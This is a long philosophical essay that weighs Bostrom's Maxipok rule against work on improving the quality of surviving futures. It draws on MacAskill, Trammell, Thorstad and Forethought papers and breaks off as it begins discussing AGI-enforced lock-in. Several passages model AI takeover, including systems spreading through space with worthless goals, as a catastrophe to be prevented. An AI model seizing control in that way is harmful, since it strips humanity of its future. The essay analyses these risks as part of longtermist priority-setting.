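A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a counterexample cannot refute a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might realistically follow. The reader wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, as well as a proof that some exist. That is reasonable, and a single example about an invented government doesn't provide such guidance. But people who already know that a proposal would permanently reduce the future's value by 5% have no reason to use a rule that ignores the loss.

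### Worlds that needed saving

Multiplying S by F can mislead when the same conditions lower both numbers. A world close to catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways, so its future may be poor even if it is saved. Trammell raised this possibility in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), and he and MacAskill later quantified it.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe. A badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. Averaging the two gives an F of 10% and a risk of 20%, the same figures as before. Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are in the badly run world is

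(0.38 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = 0.95.

The expected F of the world they have saved is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. An extra percentage point of S is worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be.

This widens the gap between the two problems. Ending all risk in the example would add only 0.38 percentage points to expected value, rather than the two points that simple multiplication gave. Making every surviving future as good as possible would still add about 70 points, so the ratio between the two gains rises from 36 to roughly 185.

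The 1.9% figure applies to work that cuts risk in proportion to how high it already is. But some dangers have little to do with how well people run their affairs. An asteroid is as likely to strike a good world as a bad one, so deflecting it saves an average world, with an F of 10%. Trammell originally contrasted asteroids with nuclear war, arguing that wars are more likely in worlds where people are incurably violent. A commenter replied that much of the nuclear risk comes from accidents, and Trammell agreed that preventing nuclear war might then be much like deflecting asteroids.

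How good the future would be if we avoided an AI takeover depends a lot on why the risk is high. If it is high because reckless companies and governments are racing each other, a narrow escape would leave the same people in charge. MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case in which worlds that needed saving from AI would tend to have better prospects than average. Nobody knows how much capability an ideal algorithm could get out of a given amount of computation. If it is a great deal, AI will become dangerous faster, which raises the risk of takeover, but each unit of computation could also produce more value in the long run. MacAskill and Trammell think the effect of recklessness is stronger, mainly because they doubt the steps in the second argument, but they call the matter debatable.

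It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument, because the 1% and 38% are invented and nobody has data on how good a world is after it narrowly avoids extinction. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Trammell's post in 2022, said he had used the argument in several places but was unsure of ever getting a useful conclusion from it. The direction of the effect seems plausible, but the fivefold discount is only an illustration.

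### If the expected future is bad

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If F were −0.1 and S were 0.8, the expected value of the future would be −0.08. Raising S by a point would lower it to −0.081, so survival work would do harm in expectation. Raising F by a point would still add 0.008, as it did when F was positive.

Suppose someone expects surviving futures to be worth 0.1 on average, apart from some chance of one as bad as the best feasible future is good. F turns negative once that chance passes about 9%. If the other surviving futures are worth only 0.01 on average, a chance of about 1% is enough. A lower F strengthens the case that flourishing is the larger problem, but it also means that a smaller chance of a terrible future would give survival a negative expected value.

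On some theories of value, a far smaller chance of a terrible future would be enough to make survival bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a view on which goodness has a ceiling but badness does not, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. A happy, prosperous civilisation in one solar system already comes close to the ceiling, and roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. On this view, anyone who gives more than about one chance in 10²² to a future that devotes all of them to suffering must conclude that human survival has negative expected value.

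A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone deliberately creates to threaten altruists. The argument is weaker for beings that can't choose to end their lives, such as animals, or digital minds whose owners control whether they run.

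Individual worlds can also differ from the average. In Trammell's 2018 example, human violence either fades away, and the future is very good, or keeps returning in wars and mass torture, and the future is worse than extinction. The future could be good in expectation, so that deflecting an asteroid is worthwhile, while preventing a world war mostly preserves worlds where violence keeps returning. MacAskill and Trammell accept that F could be negative in the worlds that survival work saves, even if it is positive overall. The separate case for protecting people alive now does not depend on F.

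### If later risk stays high

The constant q, which dropped out of the SF model, matters a great deal when comparing survival work with causes such as global poverty. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

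Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything that follows, so the benefit is f × r × v/r = fv. The level of risk cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 2% or 20%. A high P(doom) makes getting through this century more urgent, but if the danger recurs every century, it also reduces the value of doing so.

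Thorstad tried several ways of rescuing the astronomical figures. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth less than five times as much as the present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every century instead would be worth five-ninths as much as one century. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, he notes that abolishing the risk for all time would have infinite value in the model, but he knows of no proposal that would do it.

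The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, which assumed a population of a billion for a billion years. Thorstad (2023) calculated in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that at 20% risk per century, the expected number of future lives is about four billion. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk would have to be below about two in a million per century.

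A "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety, would restore the large numbers. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 of a century. Thorstad argues that neither growing wisdom, nor richer societies' spending on safety, nor settling other planets is likely to bring risk down that far. But he leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage such risks. That is a large omission because the dispute over doom is mostly about AI, though he says that a paper of that length could not deal with it.

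High later risk weakens the case for long-term work of either kind against helping people now, but it has much less effect on the choice between S and F. Suppose this century's risk is 20%. If later centuries are equally dangerous, an extra percentage point of S is worth 0.05v, and a 1% improvement in every century is worth 0.04v. If later risk is only 0.1%, the two are worth 10v and 8v. Both benefits are 200 times larger, but their ratio is unchanged.

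The ratio would change if some actions affected q. MacAskill and Trammell think that work to reduce risk in later centuries would resemble trajectory-improving work more than present survival work, which would strengthen their case. They also expect worlds that narrowly escape one catastrophe to face a higher risk of the next, so a saved world would have a lower q as well as a lower F.

### If others would use the resources

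If humans died out, another species might eventually use the resources humans would have used. Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone disappeared. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals would then leave a fair chance of a valuable future. S is therefore higher than estimates of human extinction suggest.

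They think there is perhaps an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. To see how this affects F, suppose that value is proportional to resources, and that humans and aliens would each achieve 10% of the value possible with the resources they control. Suppose also that aliens would eventually reach half of the resources humans could otherwise use, and that the two civilisations would split that half equally if both existed.

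The aliens produce 0.05 alone, and the two civilisations produce 0.1 together. Human survival therefore adds 0.05, half of what it would add in an empty universe. If humans used their share perfectly, the total would be 0.775, and the human contribution would be 0.725. F is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.725, or about 7% instead of 10%. With S still at 0.8, non-flourishing becomes a problem 54 times as large as non-survival, up from 36 times.

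An AI takeover differs from a pandemic here because the AI systems might themselves spread through space. If they filled their share with worthless structures, the aliens would have only a quarter of the resources and would produce a value of 0.025, less than if nothing had spread from Earth. On a literal reading of the SF model, the takeover would then count as a form of survival, because its value is clearly negative rather than near zero. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to win the argument by relabelling takeover prevention as work on flourishing, so for this comparison they set the zero point at a takeover by AI systems that spread, feel nothing and pursue a worthless goal.

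In this example, preventing such a takeover preserves 0.075 of value, while preventing human extinction by a pandemic that leaves no successor preserves 0.05. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is therefore worth one and a half times as much as reducing pandemic risk by the same amount, although the two reductions would count equally under a binary estimate of doom.

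## Whether surviving futures differ much in value

A low F does not by itself make work on F worthwhile. If every future in which civilisation survives would be about equally valuable, or if nobody alive today can affect how valuable it will be, then raising S is the only way to raise the expected value of the future. The binary and graded readings would then imply the same priorities, even if they gave very different figures for doom.

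### What Dichotomy claims

Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures cluster at two levels of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a precise version with two parts. First, a large share of the probability falls on futures with value near zero, another large share falls on futures with some high positive value, and very little falls in between. Second, no action that people could take would move the outcome outside those two clusters.

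Maxipok also requires the differences within each cluster to be very small. Suppose S is 0.8 and every surviving future is worth at least 0.9, so that all of them are near-best by MacAskill's definition. If they are all worth exactly 0.9, ending every risk to survival would add 0.18 to expected value, and raising the surviving futures to 1 would add 0.08, which is less but not negligible. If they were all worth 0.98, raising them to 1 would add only 0.016.

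The upper cluster also doesn't have to be close to the best feasible future. Suppose competition between cultures pushed every surviving civilisation into the same mediocre form, worth 10% as much as the best feasible future, and nobody could prevent it. The expected loss would be at least 90%, but only work on survival would be useful. Critics of Maxipok therefore have to show both that surviving futures differ in value and that people can influence which one they get.

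Surviving futures seem to vary greatly in value. A dictator with permanent control of the world could try to make it as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything in between. Defenders of Dichotomy therefore need a reason to think that almost no surviving futures fall in the middle.

### Would decent societies end up in the same place?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve roughly 90%. The analogy is to a planet's gravity. An object either comes close enough to fall into orbit or crash, or it escapes.

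An immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. If moral beliefs are strongly motivating in themselves, the dictator might avoid learning it to keep their existing preferences. In either case, competition couldn't correct the dictator, who would have no rivals. However, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a dictator would, under good conditions, probably work out what was good and pursue it.

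Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement on their value among people with very different outlooks, which optimists can point to, may not last. Someone who thinks only pleasant experiences matter and someone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what you want will both support curing malaria. Once technology allows people to design minds from scratch, the first might want beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider close to worthless. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction has taken them far apart.

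Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. People today judge it by modern values, so they approve of the changes that led to those values. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups organised and protested, but chickens, people who don't yet exist, and digital minds designed never to complain can't do this.

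A more interesting argument is that if future people are enormously rich, they could end up devoting nearly all of their resources to moral aims, even if their wish to do good is faint. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra dollar of x adds less than the one before, while each dollar of y adds about the same amount. Take U = 100 ln(x) + 0.001y. This person spends only on themselves until x reaches $100,000, when another dollar of either kind of spending would add the same satisfaction, and puts everything beyond that into moral aims. With a million dollars, they put 90% into moral aims, and with a billion, 99.99%.

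The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that resources go to whichever preferences weaken most slowly as they are satisfied. Those can include selfish preferences. Some people might want to own galaxies, or to live twice as long and then twice as long again. One person's wish to be the richest has a limit, but many people who share that wish can compete without end. People can also have mistaken moral preferences and spend their money on, for example, endless temples to the wrong god. The little evidence that exists is discouraging. Forethought estimates that billionaires have about $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

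Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, which would probably remove some moral disagreement. But people would have to want advice that might overturn their values. Politicians generally pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it.

Settling whether moral truths exist doesn't help much either. If they do, they may strike most people as alien, and people who learn them may not act on them. If they don't, people have to reach the same answer through reflection with no common fact to guide them. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and shared human taste is a weak guide to that when so many kinds of minds are possible.

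A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued, on the other side, that people who want to do whatever is best are all uncertain about the same question. Theorems about rational agreement suggest that if they pool their information, their beliefs should converge, and so should their choices. The commenter recognized that this doesn't work for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no fact will settle their disagreement. The theorems also assume that everyone starts from the same prior probabilities, and different starting points are a large part of ethical disagreement. So the argument gives some reason to expect convergence among a minority of unusually open-minded people, which matters for trade, but not among everyone.

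### A ceiling on value

Surviving futures could also be about equally good because value runs out. On a bounded version of utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f always rises but never passes a ceiling. If the ceiling is low, any decent future comes close to it.

The common-sense utopia makes a ceiling on value attractive. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes it as a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on a restored Earth without war and with very little animal suffering. Few people would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something better still and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If refusing is right, the utopia already has a sizeable share of all the value there could be. A ceiling also avoids the conclusion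 that a tiny chance of an enormous gain justifies any sacrifice.

But the ceiling must be low enough for most surviving futures to get near it and high enough that the present world isn't already near it. If the present world were already near it, the future would offer little to gain.

The ceiling must also apply to the right total. Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. The existing total B is then huge and the human contribution x is tiny. The curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so the value humans add, f(B + x) − f(B), is approximately f′(B) × x. Doubling the human contribution would therefore roughly double the value it adds, as if there were no ceiling. Decisions made today would also depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens had fared, which seems absurd.

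To get around this, we could apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes, but suffering then causes a problem. Let one unit of good be what a common-sense utopia around one star provides, and let x units count for x/(1 + x). One star system scores 0.5, and all 10²² star systems within reach would score almost exactly 1. Suffering counts in the same way, with a minus sign. Suppose a civilisation fills every star system with good lives except one, which contains one unit of suffering. If we score the good and the bad separately and add the results, the total is about 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. One bad star system therefore halves the civilisation's value, and a second would cut it to a third.

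We could instead subtract the suffering first and apply the ceiling afterwards. The same civilisation then scores almost exactly 1 despite its suffering, as Dichotomy requires. But a future in which happiness and suffering across millions of galaxies cancel out exactly would score 0, and adding a single star system of common-sense utopia would raise that score to 0.5, even though the suffering in all those galaxies is unchanged.

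Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures come close to the best on that view, and "fussy" if few do. The only bounded view they find easygoing is the version that subtracts first, and they think its problems make it implausible. They may be dismissing it too quickly, because the objection to it rests on an intuition about cosmic quantities, and so does the refusal to gamble away the common-sense utopia. Someone who is surer of the refusal could reasonably accept the strange result about galaxies. But they would also need a limit on how bad things can get. Otherwise, a tiny chance of a vast hell would make survival bad in expectation, and a low upper limit on value would no longer support Maxipok.

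### Valorium

The middle could also be empty if the best use of resources were so much better than any other that nothing else counted. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If only pleasure matters, valorium is the computing process that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made anything else, however pleasant, would achieve almost nothing compared with one that made valorium. The essay's test is whether the near-best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as the other beneficial uses that civilisations are likely to choose.

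The word "likely" matters here because a kind of future can be rare among possible futures and still be likely. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but people can deliberately produce rare arrangements, as General Motors does when it makes cars.

Some evidence points towards extreme differences. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half rated the first at least twice as intense as the second. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may work the same way. Both could be true if feelings rise logarithmically within each kind of experience but differ hugely between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins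 might be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby might be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

The essay also offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by the rest of the ten years at a level no better than being unconscious. If the best possible experience were 1,500 times as good as your own best moments, the second option would be worth more. Most people wouldn't take it, or at least wouldn't find the choice obvious, perhaps because they can't imagine an experience that good. Evolution never selected for happiness, and intense pain was more useful than intense joy because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can't gain anything comparable so fast. Minds with a different origin might feel joys as strong as the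 worst human pains.

The essay ends up agnostic about valorium. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean further towards extreme differences in value, because future beings could use resources in so many ways. They add that if value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society spanning the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of the possible value, because humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies.

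Arguments of this kind create a problem for the case that F is low. If ordinary uses of resources are worth less than a thousandth of the best, then a surviving civilisation that makes no valorium is worth less than 0.001. That is below MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off for a near-zero future, so it would count as an existential catastrophe and lower S instead of F. The same is true of a common-sense utopia around one star, if value is proportional to resources. For S to be high and F low, much of the probability must fall on futures in between, worth perhaps 1% or 20% of the best.

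### How a good future could fall short

A future could end up in that middle range by getting most things right and a few things badly wrong. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people with very different moral outlooks judge the present world to be a moral catastrophe. Many religious people believe that most of humanity follows the wrong faith, while people who think distance and nationality don't matter morally see a catastrophe in the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases.

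A common-sense utopia could have flaws of this size without its citizens noticing. They might own digital minds as people now own software, leaving those minds far worse off than they could be. If they gave digital minds the vote instead, the minds could multiply until they outnumbered everyone else and ran society on values that humans would find empty. They might leave other star systems as nature reserves, which some environmentalists would applaud but other people would see as a waste of nearly everything. They might fill space with blissful beings who never achieve or understand anything, or with accomplished beings who would have been far happier as something simpler. Whatever they choose, some serious moral view implies that they have lost most of the value they could have achieved.

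In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of independent factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would increase the product to about 0.64, while raising any other score to 1 would barely change it. If value works this way, improving the future mostly means finding the one factor that has gone wrong, and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

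MacAskill and Moorhouse also give figures for five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future scores 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Dividing the first score by the second gives an F of about 6.5%. About half of all futures score below 0.01, and only 8% score above 0.1. The distribution has a long, smooth tail and no second cluster, so F can be low even if Dichotomy fails.

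But the result depends heavily on the number of factors, which is arbitrary. With two factors, the same calculation gives an F of about 26%, and with ten, about 2%. The result also depends on multiplying the scores. If flaws were subtracted from the total instead, the future with six scores would be worth 0.78. Multiplication fits some familiar cases, such as a person who has everything except freedom from chronic pain. The model assumes that it also fits whole civilisations, which is a moral judgement.

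Moorhouse has cautioned that even a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best could contain joy, freedom and discovery far beyond everything humanity has achieved. If value is proportional to resources, such a future would be as good as one in which ideal societies fill 200,000 galaxies, by his and MacAskill's count of galaxies. Someone who cares mainly about whether people will live well can therefore accept all the arguments for a low F and still regard most surviving futures as a success.

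### What trade could rescue

We might reach a near-best future even if not everyone aims for it. In a moral trade, people with different values make an exchange that each side thinks improves the world. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent negotiators could easily find such bargains and write contracts that nobody could break. Forethought considers moral trade the most likely route to a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would be that good.

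Trade works well when people want different things. If two groups each want as much of the universe as possible for their own very specific purpose, they have little to exchange. They might find some hybrid, such as beings who are both blissful and wise, but an arrangement that is close to ideal for one precise goal is unlikely to be close to ideal for another. Sharing an interest can make trade harder. For example, two groups devoted to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

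If the correct view is one on which more resources are always better, a lot depends on how much its supporters control before any trading starts. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists' share of the people with unlimited appetite for resources will be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists would be 1% of the people competing for the distant galaxies, and only some of them would hold the correct view.

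Agreements could also help people who care only a little about doing good. Suppose a thousand people each get one unit of satisfaction from a dollar spent on themselves, and 0.01 from a dollar anyone spends on a cause they all support. Each does better by spending selfishly, whatever the others do. But if all of them gave a dollar to the cause, each would get ten units instead of one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that such gains could be significant if future people care somewhat about moral goods but more about their private ones. To get these gains, they would need a way to bind one another to pay.

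Bargaining also allows extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries one out. If someone does, the damage may outweigh a great deal of good, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. If threats consume even a small but meaningful share of resources, Forethought thinks a mostly great future is likely only on views that cap value after subtracting the bad from the good and don't weigh bad things much more heavily than good ones. If people can prevent threats, trade would be enough for such a future on every view it considers except those on which value keeps growing with resources. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in any depth, which is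 a serious gap because its conclusions depend so heavily on them.

Trade can also fail for more ordinary reasons. If only a few people have power, perhaps none of them will hold the correct view. A majority could ban something that a minority values above everything else, even if the majority cares little about it. Trade also depends on timing, because people who aren't yet rich might give up their claim to distant galaxies for a comfortable life, but once they have that life, they have less reason to trade because only the galaxies are left for them to want.

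In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% after meeting some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10% after working through them. These figures are judgements, and the essays do not derive them. But his estimate rose fivefold or tenfold in three years, which suggests that no one should rely much on a particular value of F.

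### If groups divide the universe between them

Different groups may end up controlling different parts of space, each with its own values. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this undermines Dichotomy even if valorium exists. Suppose value is proportional to resources, and some groups make valorium while the rest produce almost nothing of worth. The value of the future is then proportional to the share of resources that the valorium-makers control, which could be 3%, 30% or 90%. Slightly raising their share before space is divided would slightly raise that value. Individuals can similarly split their own budgets between selfish and moral aims.

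A ceiling on value complicates this, because a small region of good lives might be enough to reach it. But groups in other regions could still lower the total by creating suffering. If there is no limit to how bad that suffering can be, the total could fall anywhere from fairly good to terrible.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that division might support Dichotomy instead. If there were vast numbers of groups, their differences would average out, so most futures would have about the same total value, and that total would be hard to influence. The priority would then be to avoid extinction before the division. The commenter accepted that the original argument works if there are only a few groups.

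The point about averages is correct. Suppose all groups are the same size and each independently has a 10% chance of making valorium. With ten groups, the value of the future averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.095, so it could easily be 0 or 0.2. With ten thousand groups, the standard deviation is 0.003, and nearly every future is worth about 0.1. Converting one of those groups would add only 0.0001.

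However, even if averaging across groups removes the effect of luck, people could still change the average. If they could raise every group's chance from 10% to 11%, for instance through better rules for dividing up space or a better culture before anyone leaves, the value of the future would rise by a tenth however many groups there were. The groups also wouldn't be independent, since they would all come from the same civilisation and might share its mistakes. So the objection implies that it is harder to influence the future by working on one group at a time, and more important to influence what the groups have in common.

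### Uncertainty about value

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or whether valorium exists. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one puts some probability in the middle, so a person who is unsure about Dichotomy shouldn't act as if it were certain.

In MacAskill's illustration, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so ending all risk to survival would add 0.02 and solving the failure to flourish would add 0.72. If Dichotomy holds and S is still 0.8, every surviving future is worth 1, so ending all risk to survival would add 0.2 and there is nothing to gain on F. When these gains are weighted by credence in Dichotomy, failing to flourish remains the larger problem until that credence passes about 78%.

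This calculation assumes that the best feasible future is equally valuable whichever theory is true. If it would be ten times as valuable under Dichotomy, the break-even point drops from 78% to 26%. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons why the stakes might be higher under Dichotomy. One is that societies converge only if objective moral truths exist, and that less is at stake without them. The essay replies that people could fail to converge even if such truths exist. A commenter also rejected the claim that less is at stake without them, arguing that plenty of philosophers who deny objective moral truths would still say, just as seriously, that they ought to help the poor.

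Valorium is a harder case, because comparing theories by how much they imply is at stake can let the least likely one dominate. It seems natural to say that more is at stake if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones than if they are only ten times better. Suppose, then, that someone gives 90% credence to a theory on which the ratio is ten, 9% to one on which it is a thousand and 0.9% to one on which it is 100,000. Multiplying each ratio by its credence gives 9, 90 and 900, so the least likely theory dominates. A theory with a ratio of ten billion would dominate that one unless its credence were extremely small, and the expected value never settles on a finite number. The essay takes this as a sign that something is wrong with comparing the theories in that way.

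How to compare different views of value is open to dispute, and the choice of method affects practical decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two plans. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They split credence equally between a utilitarian view with no limits on value, a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad, and a view that limits both. If the difference in value between the best future and extinction is set equal across the three views, the cautious plan wins easily and the ambitious one looks far worse than extinction. If the typical variation in value between outcomes is set equal instead, the cautious plan is only slightly better. A third method, which compares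 the views in pairs based on what they have in common, strongly favours the ambitious plan.

Two people could therefore agree on every probability, including how likely each moral theory is to be true, and still disagree about whether to accept four times the risk of extinction for a better chance of a great future. Uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, but giving up Dichotomy doesn't imply that one should take risks with survival.

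### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the objection that a counterexample cannot refute a rule of thumb. He agrees with rejecting the stronger claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good should follow Maxipok. He had argued against that claim himself, even while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other rules might work better. But he objects that the precise version of Maxipok is much stronger than what its supporters believed, and so needs a much stronger version of Dichotomy than Bostrom probably held.

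Another commenter suggested that the rule might be easier to agree on in practice. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent, or even on a procedure for deciding. A rule that leaves out some valuable options could still do more good than the alternatives if many more people can follow it together.

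Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker Dichotomy. It concerns things that could become locked in, with predictable long-term effects, and that would move civilisation away from the best outcomes. He suspects that most of them would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Each of those would then be an existential catastrophe in its own right, so preventing it would already be a priority under Maxipok. He accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but thinks the weaker claim could still be enough to guide many decisions.

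Whether Cotton-Barratt's claim is true depends on how value works. In the five-factor model, suppose that a lock-in permanently fixes one factor below its average of 0.5. Only one such lock-in in ten would fix it below 0.05 and so lose more than 90% of the expected value. If something like valorium exists, almost any permanent mistake about what to produce would lose more than that. Many of the examples in *No Easy Eutopia*, such as filling the universe with the wrong kind of happy beings, are supposed to lose nearly all value, so they support Cotton-Barratt's claim better than they support the case against Maxipok.

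Yet accepting the weaker Dichotomy wouldn't make preventing takeovers and pandemics the top priority. If permanently adopting the wrong theory of wellbeing is an existential catastrophe, then Bostrom's Maxipok rule supports work on institutions and moral reflection for the same reason it supports work on alignment. The rule would still hold, but people who followed it would have to devote much of their effort to problems that hardly anyone has in mind when giving a P(doom).

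## Whether improvements would last

Surviving futures may differ enormously in value, but this affects priorities only if present choices have lasting effects on which one comes about. The most common objection to trajectory-improving work, which aims mainly to raise F, is that its effects would wash out. Empires fall, laws lapse, and children drop some of their parents' values. MacAskill defines an action's effects as washed out by time T if the action makes at most a negligible predictable difference to the value of any time after T. Extinction looks like an exception because nobody would remain to undo it.

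A reform that makes civilisation 5% better for a thousand years and then vanishes adds about one part in 20 million to the value of a billion-year future. If the reform lasts, it adds 5%. But it doesn't have to be certain to last. In MacAskill's illustration, an extra percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one of S, so a one-point improvement in F with a one in eight chance of lasting would be as good as an extra point of S. For someone who puts both S and F at 0.5, the improvement in F would have to be certain to last to be as good.

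### What the objection would leave standing

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name "persistence skepticism" for the view that only extinction has lasting effects. A persistence sceptic should follow a narrower rule than Maxipok and maximise the probability that a civilisation of human origin survives. Maxipok also aims to prevent other existential catastrophes, such as permanent dictatorships, but a sceptic thinks that every dictatorship eventually fades.

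The narrower rule gives no reason to prevent a takeover by AI systems that go on to build their own civilisation, because that civilisation would have originated with humans even if the systems killed everyone. A sceptic who followed this rule would therefore have to drop the best-known kind of survival work, AI alignment, which Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* ranked as the highest priority. They would still prioritise pandemic defence. People alive now would still have good reason to prevent a takeover that might kill them, but that reason doesn't depend on the far future.

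Most people who fear a takeover think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that this is a judgement about how an event this century would permanently affect the quality of civilisation. Someone who feels able to make that judgement has little reason to refuse to ask whether the far future would be better with the United States or China as the dominant power. A sceptic could reasonably reply that human societies resemble one another much more than any of them resembles an AI civilisation, but this reply still accepts that some effects on quality last.

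Even the benefit of preventing extinction depends on how humanity compares with the other species or aliens that might take its place. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, this part of space would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth a quarter of what it would be if nothing could replace humanity.

Later events can also erase the benefits of survival work. For example, humanity might escape a pandemic and then die in a war. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models such events. If they have a constant annual probability r, the difference an action makes lasts 1/r years on average. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on pandemic prevention with spending it on public health programmes that provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life.

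According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, if humanity settles other stars, pandemic prevention does more good when r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, and more generous ones raise the Earth-only threshold to 0.006. He considers the challenge serious but not fatal.

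A better institution would end if civilisation did, but people could also replace it while civilisation survives. Suppose that each year civilisation has one chance in 100 million of ending and a constitution has one chance in a thousand of falling. Saving civilisation then makes a difference for 100 million years on average, and improving the constitution for about a thousand. This 100,000 to 1 advantage for survival work outweighs even Forethought's highest ratio in favour of flourishing, 9,801 to 1. The case for trajectory-improving work therefore depends on institutions or values being nearly as durable as civilisation, and no human institution has come close to that.

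### An AI that enforces a constitution

Lock-in is entry into a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Past rulers couldn't achieve it, partly because they died and couldn't control what their successors valued. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would remove these limits. Forethought summarises their argument by imagining a dominant country, alliance or company that wants to make a constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

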